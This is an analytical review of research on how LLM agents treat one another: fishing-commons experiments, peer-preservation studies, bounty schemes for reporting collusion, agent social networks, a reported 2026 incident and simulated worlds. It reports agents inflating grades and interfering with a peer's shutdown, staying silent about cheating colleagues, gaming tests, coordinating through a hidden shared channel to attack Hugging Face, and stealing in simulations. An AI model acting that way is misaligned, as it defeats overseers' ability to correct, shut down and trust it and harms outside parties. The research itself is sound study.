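In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents fish in a shared lake without telling them the payoffs. The agents did not know how fast the fish reproduced or how their effort would affect later catches. In each round, an agent decided how hard to fish, could pay to punish another agent, and saw how some of the others had fared. Each agent then proposed a rule for the group in plain language, the agents voted, and the winning rule went into everyone's next prompt. A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

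The lake had a harsh version and a rich version. With a capacity of 100 fish, for example, the stock would grow by at most 5 fish per round in the harsh version and 15 in the rich one. Some agents began with an altruistic belief, such as that the lake should be preserved for future generations, and others with a selfish one. In the rich lake, groups running on DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30. In the harsh lake, groups running on the smaller models soon collapsed, whatever their agents believed at the start.

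To see what helped groups survive, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both, for three of the models. Groups with neither survived for 16.2 rounds on average, those that could only learn from successful peers for 17.6, and those that could only vote for 27.1. The reported averages imply about 23 rounds for groups with both, so groups that voted collapsed sooner when they could also learn from peers. An agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock collapses, and by then others may have copied it. Accepted cheats spread through Vaid's coding teams in a similar way, because they looked like success.

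Voting did not help every model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3. A group can also agree on a bad rule. GPT-4o mini's agents had more similar norms than any other model's agents, but their groups were among those that collapsed quickly in the harsh lake. In the rich lake, some altruistic groups fished so little that members starved.

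These comparisons varied the vote and the learning but left punishment in place, so they don't show how much punishment contributed. In a simpler simulation with programmed agents, switching punishment off after 15 rounds made the fish run out sooner. For language models, the experiment supports the more limited conclusion that an explicit, shared rule can hold a group together better than imitation does.

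### Shielding a peer

Ozer and colleagues found that between none and 90 per cent of agents in coding teams told their user about a cheating colleague, depending on the model. Agents' reluctance to punish at their own expense should not matter here, because reporting a colleague usually takes no more than a sentence. In other experiments, some models actively protected a peer from correction, a behaviour that Potter and colleagues (2026) named peer preservation.

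*Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* repeated part of that work with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent had to grade a second agent's work, or manage files on a server that held the second agent, and learned that the second agent faced shutdown. The files or the first agent's memory also described the two agents' past cooperation, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The experimenters counted how often the first agent inflated the grade, interfered with the shutdown or otherwise broke its instructions to save the second agent.

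All five models showed some of this behaviour, and in most scenarios it was more common when the two agents had worked well together. The exact rates are less certain. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran Gemini with their set-up unchanged.

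For four models in the replication, the experimenters replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who would be fired after a bad grade. The models protected the employee about as much as they had protected the agent. They may therefore be lenient towards anyone who faces a severe penalty, particularly someone with whom they have got on well, rather than loyal to AI systems specifically.

The threatened agent had also mostly done poor work rather than broken a rule, and a model that inflates a struggling colleague's grade might still report one that cheats. But the experiments also resemble peer discipline in that the grading agent knew what its report would lead to. If harsh consequences make agents less honest, a strict penalty for misconduct could reduce reporting and make the team look better behaved than it is. It might help to keep graders unaware of the consequences, or to choose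 graders who have never worked with the agent they assess.

Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. Open refusal also hinders oversight, but the person in charge at least learns about it. Hidden protection may leave evidence too. In 99 per cent of the Kimi K2.5 runs with such behaviour, the written reasoning included both an acknowledgement of the conflict with the instructions and a justification for going ahead.

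More capable models do not reliably protect their peers more or less than weaker models do. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect peers more, though the trend was uneven. More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

### Paying agents to report

If agents do not report one another unprompted, a developer could give them a reason to. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) borrows this idea from competition law. Collusion here means cooperating in a way the agents are not supposed to, for instance by keeping prices high. Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member that confesses. MAN avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing a price-fixing cartel of truck manufacturers in Europe, while the European Commission fined other members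 a total of 2.93 billion euros.

Suppose two coding agents use the same forbidden shortcut, which is worth 5 points to each as long as both keep quiet. The first agent to report the shortcut keeps its 5 points and receives 2 more. An agent that is reported loses 20 points, or 10 if it then confesses too. Each agent does better by reporting, whether or not it expects the other to report first, so an agreement to keep quiet is hard to keep even though both would be better off overall if neither could report.

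Idowu and colleagues also propose monitoring agents that collect a bounty for each report an overseer confirms. These agents may take part in the work or only observe it. The proposal does not include results. The closest working example they cite is a rule for pricing algorithms, not language models, that protects the first seller to cut its price.

A bounty also gives agents a motive to make false reports. If an agent earns 10 points for a confirmed report and loses 2 for a rejected one, it gains on average by reporting whenever the chance of confirmation is above one in six. Increasing the penalty to 10 raises that threshold to one half. This discourages invented accusations, but also reports from an honest agent that has seen something suspicious and is only 40 per cent sure. Idowu and colleagues add that agents could collude by taking turns to report each other for the reward, and that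 reported agents might retaliate.

Penalties and rewards work only if an agent's record stays with it, but a developer can easily copy, modify or restart an agent. Idowu and colleagues also recommend changing agents' identifiers regularly so that they cannot form lasting partnerships. The overseer would then need a private record of which agent has which identifier, or the changes would make the penalties and rewards ineffective.

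*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that could handle some of these problems. An agent could disclose confidential information only through approved channels. It would report to internal compliance staff first, and to an outside auditor or a regulator only if the matter was urgent or the internal report had failed. Someone would check the claim against logs and other evidence. A pseudonym would replace the reporting agent's name, and only designated investigators could look up the real name, which would make retaliation harder.

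They designed these rules for reports about the company that produces an agent. They think reports about other agents are perhaps the hardest to argue for, because it is unclear how much one agent knows about another. That objection is weaker in a coding team, where agents can read each other's files and often see exactly what another agent changed.

As with fines, much depends on how the overseer confirms a report, since both the majority and the automatic tests can be wrong. The overseer could avoid relying on either by comparing the code with the written specification, but it would then have to do much of the checking that peer reports were supposed to spare it.

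## Observations of agent-only social networks and deployed agents

Some evidence of how AI agents treat one another without an experimenter's prompting comes from the records of agent social networks and from the logs of a 2026 incident in which agents under test found a way to talk to one another. But nobody controlled what these agents read, and on some networks it is unclear which messages came from agents.

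### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. By 29 March it reported 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). The agents typically run on OpenClaw, a program that prompts an agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to post. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reports that their underlying models include Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini.

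Each Moltbook agent's owner writes files that set its personality, beliefs and posting habits. *When Agents Talk* (2026) therefore likens the agents to programmable personas, though some owners leave far more to the model than others. If fifty agents denounce spam, they may be following their owners' instructions.

People could also bypass the model. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that a security firm traced the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that journalists found a flaw that let people post as any agent. The forum closed for about 44 hours after the breach. Four accounts, which appeared to be acting together, later wrote about a third of the comments in Li's early data, nearly all of them on one day.

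Li tried to separate human from automated activity by its timing. An agent that follows its schedule should post at even intervals, which become uneven when a person prompts it by hand. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean. Li classed the 15.3 per cent of agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced.

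This method probably underestimates autonomy. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, with no human involved. Its score is √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. The closure could distort the scores further. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap among 20 intervals, would score 1.45 and count as human-influenced, unless Li excluded that gap.

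Li checked the method mainly against the reopening, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, which fits attentive owners returning first. But Li also reports that regular posters were unusually common over the first few days, and says this is because they did not need to be reconnected. The two explanations conflict, so the exact percentages deserve little confidence.

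Li also traced six themes that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans. None began with an agent that clearly posted on a schedule. In another of the themes, agents referred to their owners in phrases such as "my human", which appeared in 17.2 per cent of content before the closure. This looked like a spontaneous convention, but the forum's own instructions to agents contained the phrase, so they could have picked it up without reading one another.

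### Warnings about instructions

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined whether agents police one another's advice. They classed a post as "action-inducing" if it contained at least one keyword that urges action, such as "run", "must" or "how to". Of 39,026 posts, 7,173 (18.4 per cent) met this test. They then used keywords to sort 5,712 comments into norm enforcement (words such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this"), endorsement, toxicity and "other".

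Most comments fell under "other", and endorsements outnumbered warnings overall. Warnings made up a larger share of the comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts, and endorsements a slightly smaller share. Toxic comments were rare on both kinds of post. Manik and Wang chart these shares without stating the percentages, and call the difference significant without reporting a test.

The paper describes the instructions as risky, but its method does not measure risk. Advice to use a shorter title would count, while a request to paste a password might not. Longer posts are also more likely to contain one of the words, and they may attract more detailed comments of every kind. A comment can also contain a warning and still agree with the post. If one agent writes that others should never run unknown code, and another replies that running it is risky, the method records an instruction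 and an act of enforcement. The result could therefore reflect agents correcting bad advice or endorsing good advice.

### Complaints about a flood of token posts

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected more than a million posts by 148,335 agents from Moltbook's first month. To detect norms, they used software to group posts with similar meanings in the 189 submolts that had at least 100 posts. They then used a language model to classify whether the ten most typical posts in each group showed a clear norm. The model classified 406 of the 861 groups as showing one, and 130 submolts had at least one such group.

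One owner with many similar agents could produce a recurring pattern alone, so such a pattern is not necessarily a norm. Feng and colleagues checked the model's judgments against posts from mbc-20, a scheme for trading tokens through Moltbook whose posts all carry a machine-readable label. The label appeared in nearly all the posts in groups that the model linked to the scheme, and in almost none of the posts in other groups. This shows that the model can recognise a template, which is easier than recognising a norm.

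The token posts provide better evidence about disapproval. They made up 57.2 per cent of all posts in the dataset, and 96 per cent of those on 9 February. Feng and colleagues treated this flood as a natural experiment and searched 160 submolts unrelated to tokens for posts that discussed the scheme in ordinary language. Of 886 such posts, 305 were complaints, some open and others only hinting at dissatisfaction.

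| | Submolts with token posts | Submolts without token posts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of submolts | 47 | 113 |
| Discussed the scheme | 30 | 60 |
| Complained at least once | 21 | 30 |
| Complained, as a share of those that discussed it | 70% | 50% |
| Complained, as a share of all | 45% | 27% |

*Submolts unrelated to tokens. The last row and the figure of 113 follow from the counts that Feng and colleagues report.*

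Feng and colleagues suggest that the 30 complaining submolts without token posts were enforcing a norm on behalf of other communities. A simpler explanation is that their members were annoyed by what they saw elsewhere on the forum. One agent complained that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the format of the label), and an agent with such a feed might complain in whichever submolt it normally uses. With so few submolts, the gap between 70 and 50 per cent could also be due to chance. The gap in the last row is less likely to be chance, but busy submolts would tend to attract both more token posts and more complaints.

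The records also do not show whether the complaints changed anything. The complaints were separate posts, not replies to the accounts responsible, and a script that mass-produces token posts may never read the forum. About 60 per cent of all the token posts appeared on 9 February, so the flood subsided, but it might have done so without the complaints, for example because the traders had finished or the forum had blocked them.

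To find out whether an objection changes an agent's behaviour, researchers would need to compare how similar agents behaved after similar posts when only some had received objections. Moltbook has little data for this comparison. Almost two-thirds of posts in MoltNet received no comments, and only 0.5 per cent of conversations reached a reply to a reply. Even if an agent stopped posting after a complaint, its owner might have read the complaint and edited the agent's files. Manik and Wang have no record of whether any agent carried out the instructions they studied. Vaid's controlled experiments showed that a warning can stop agents from copying a cheat, so warnings on Moltbook may have influenced agents that read them, but researchers cannot confirm this from the forum's records.

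Upvotes reward an agent for its conduct, and Feng and colleagues report that agents post more after their most upvoted post. However, they measure this by the share of an agent's posts that came after that post. This share is high for any agent whose most upvoted post came early, whether or not the upvotes encouraged it to post more.

### Growing alike on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is an older network that resembles X. All its users are language models. Their owners give them a personality, or "backstory", and the models then choose whom to follow and what to post. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

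Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as random ones, so part of the resemblance between neighbours existed before they were connected. Over a year of connection, the measured similarity between neighbours' posts increased about sixfold, while agents' posts came to resemble their own backstories less. Neighbours also grew more alike among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence, but they call their work descriptive, not causal.

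A shared model could produce the same trend. In 2023 all of Chirper's agents ran on ChatGPT, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). If each agent gradually drifts from its assigned personality towards ChatGPT's usual subjects and style, any two agents will become more alike, even if they never read each other's posts. The agents without backstories do not rule this out, because they start with only the model's habits. A better test would compare connected pairs of agents with unconnected pairs of the same age. If only the connected pairs converged, influence would be a much more likely explanation.

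The sixfold increase may also partly reflect how Hashemi and Macy measured similarity, because they represented each agent by the average of its posts. If that average includes all posts so far, random differences between posts cancel out, and the averages become more alike even if the agents do not change. For example, if two agents share a weak common theme and the similarity between their single posts is 0.09, the similarity between averages of twelve posts would be about 0.55, which is six times as high.

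Knowing an agent's neighbours also helped to predict its politics. Predictions from the agent's backstory alone scored 64.2 out of 100, and adding its neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 69.2. This improvement would be expected even if neighbours had no influence on each other, because agents tend to follow others like themselves.

The results give some reason to doubt that toxic language spread strongly between neighbours. An automated classifier labelled at least one post as toxic for about 31 per cent of agents. Hashemi and Macy measured how much these agents clustered together in the network, on a scale where zero means no tendency to cluster. The result was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. One toxic post is a weak criterion because agents wrote more than 200 posts on average, but agents with at least four toxic posts also clustered less than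 people did (0.100, compared with 0.200 and 0.228).

It is harder to tell whether other agents discouraged toxicity. Four-fifths of the toxic agents received slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the remaining fifth received far more on their toxic posts. But engagement included views and comments as well as likes, so critical comments raised the score too.

### The agents that found a shared channel

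In their paper on indirect tipping, Flint and colleagues mention agents that were meant to run in isolation but found a shared channel and converged on action outside their tasks. The primary source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

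In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, none of them working for customers, to test how well they could exploit software flaws. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be exploited in the intended way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that they shared a storage system with others, and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in. Within days the agents had mailboxes, coordinators that assigned work, and conventions for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan.

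On 11 July the group began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR found 533 agents that had used the channel for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them took part.

Participation rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 only after an agent had shown that a first break-in worked, which gave the others a practical reason to join. As in Vaid's experiments, agents with impossible tasks saw a shortcut that appeared to work. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring system, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The spread also resembles large-scale conformity, and one agent's reasoning supports that reading: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

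The 90 per cent figure also describes an unusual set of agents. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the channel unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on the same research model, so many may have made the same choice for the same reasons, without much persuasion. Anderson adds that OpenAI thinks the agents deferred to one another partly because they had been trained to work under a coordinating agent.

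Influence is easier to see where agents acted against their own interests. Coordinators recruited agents for experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks. When one agent hesitated, another urged it to "please honor commit". The hesitant agent then reasoned that the benefit to others justified the sacrifice, and apparently went ahead. However, the agents believed the volunteers had little chance of a good score anyway, which made the request easier to accept.

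METR documents a little dissent. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another did not take one especially harmful step but continued with the rest.

In the clearest case of correction, an agent asked the group for consent to email a stranger and request access to data. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it. The objecting agent had made some of the discoveries behind the attack, so the group was enforcing a limit on methods while pursuing a forbidden goal. Other attempts at restraint failed. Some agents ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

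A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did so. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised concerns with the group instead, which left any decision to the agents already involved. Some might have alerted a person if they had had an obvious way to report, since some agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiments used their final reports to tell the user about a colleague's cheating.

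The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident, and METR warns that they made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators could easily have missed rare acts of dissent. The transcripts covered only agents that had interacted with the channel, so they provide no evidence about agents that never found it.

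Anderson cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute of another such case, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories across separate test runs.

### Simulated worlds that run for weeks

Long-running groups give researchers more time to observe how agents respond to one another. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich writes as an outside observer of AI Village, where agents share a goal and a group chat, and each has its own computer. An observer can see what an agent does after another agent objects, but not what it would have done without the objection.

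*Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, November 2026) describes five simulated worlds, each set to run for 15 days. The primary report is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). The platform gives agents more than 120 tools, lasting memories, and live news and weather, and lets them govern themselves by voting. Agents needed a limited supply of energy to survive, and the rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

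| Model in the world | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | Survived all 15 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | Died out within a week |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Died out within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Survived all 15 days |
| All four models | Some, including by Claude agents | 3 of 10 agents survived |

*Results as reported by Yetman.*

The Claude agents committed crimes only in the mixed world. They may have learned to do so from worse-behaved neighbours, but their circumstances were also different. An agent that loses its energy to thieves may steal to survive, or strike back at an attacker, without adopting anyone else's standards. Chance may also explain the difference, since there was only one world of each kind, and El and colleagues found that identical groups often had different outcomes.

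A more informative comparison would give several all-Claude worlds the same energy losses, but attribute them to accidents in half the worlds and to thefts by neighbours in the other half. If the agents stole equally often in both halves, scarcity would be the more likely cause. If they stole more after seeing thefts, they would be responding to their neighbours' conduct, although researchers would still have to distinguish imitation from retaliation.
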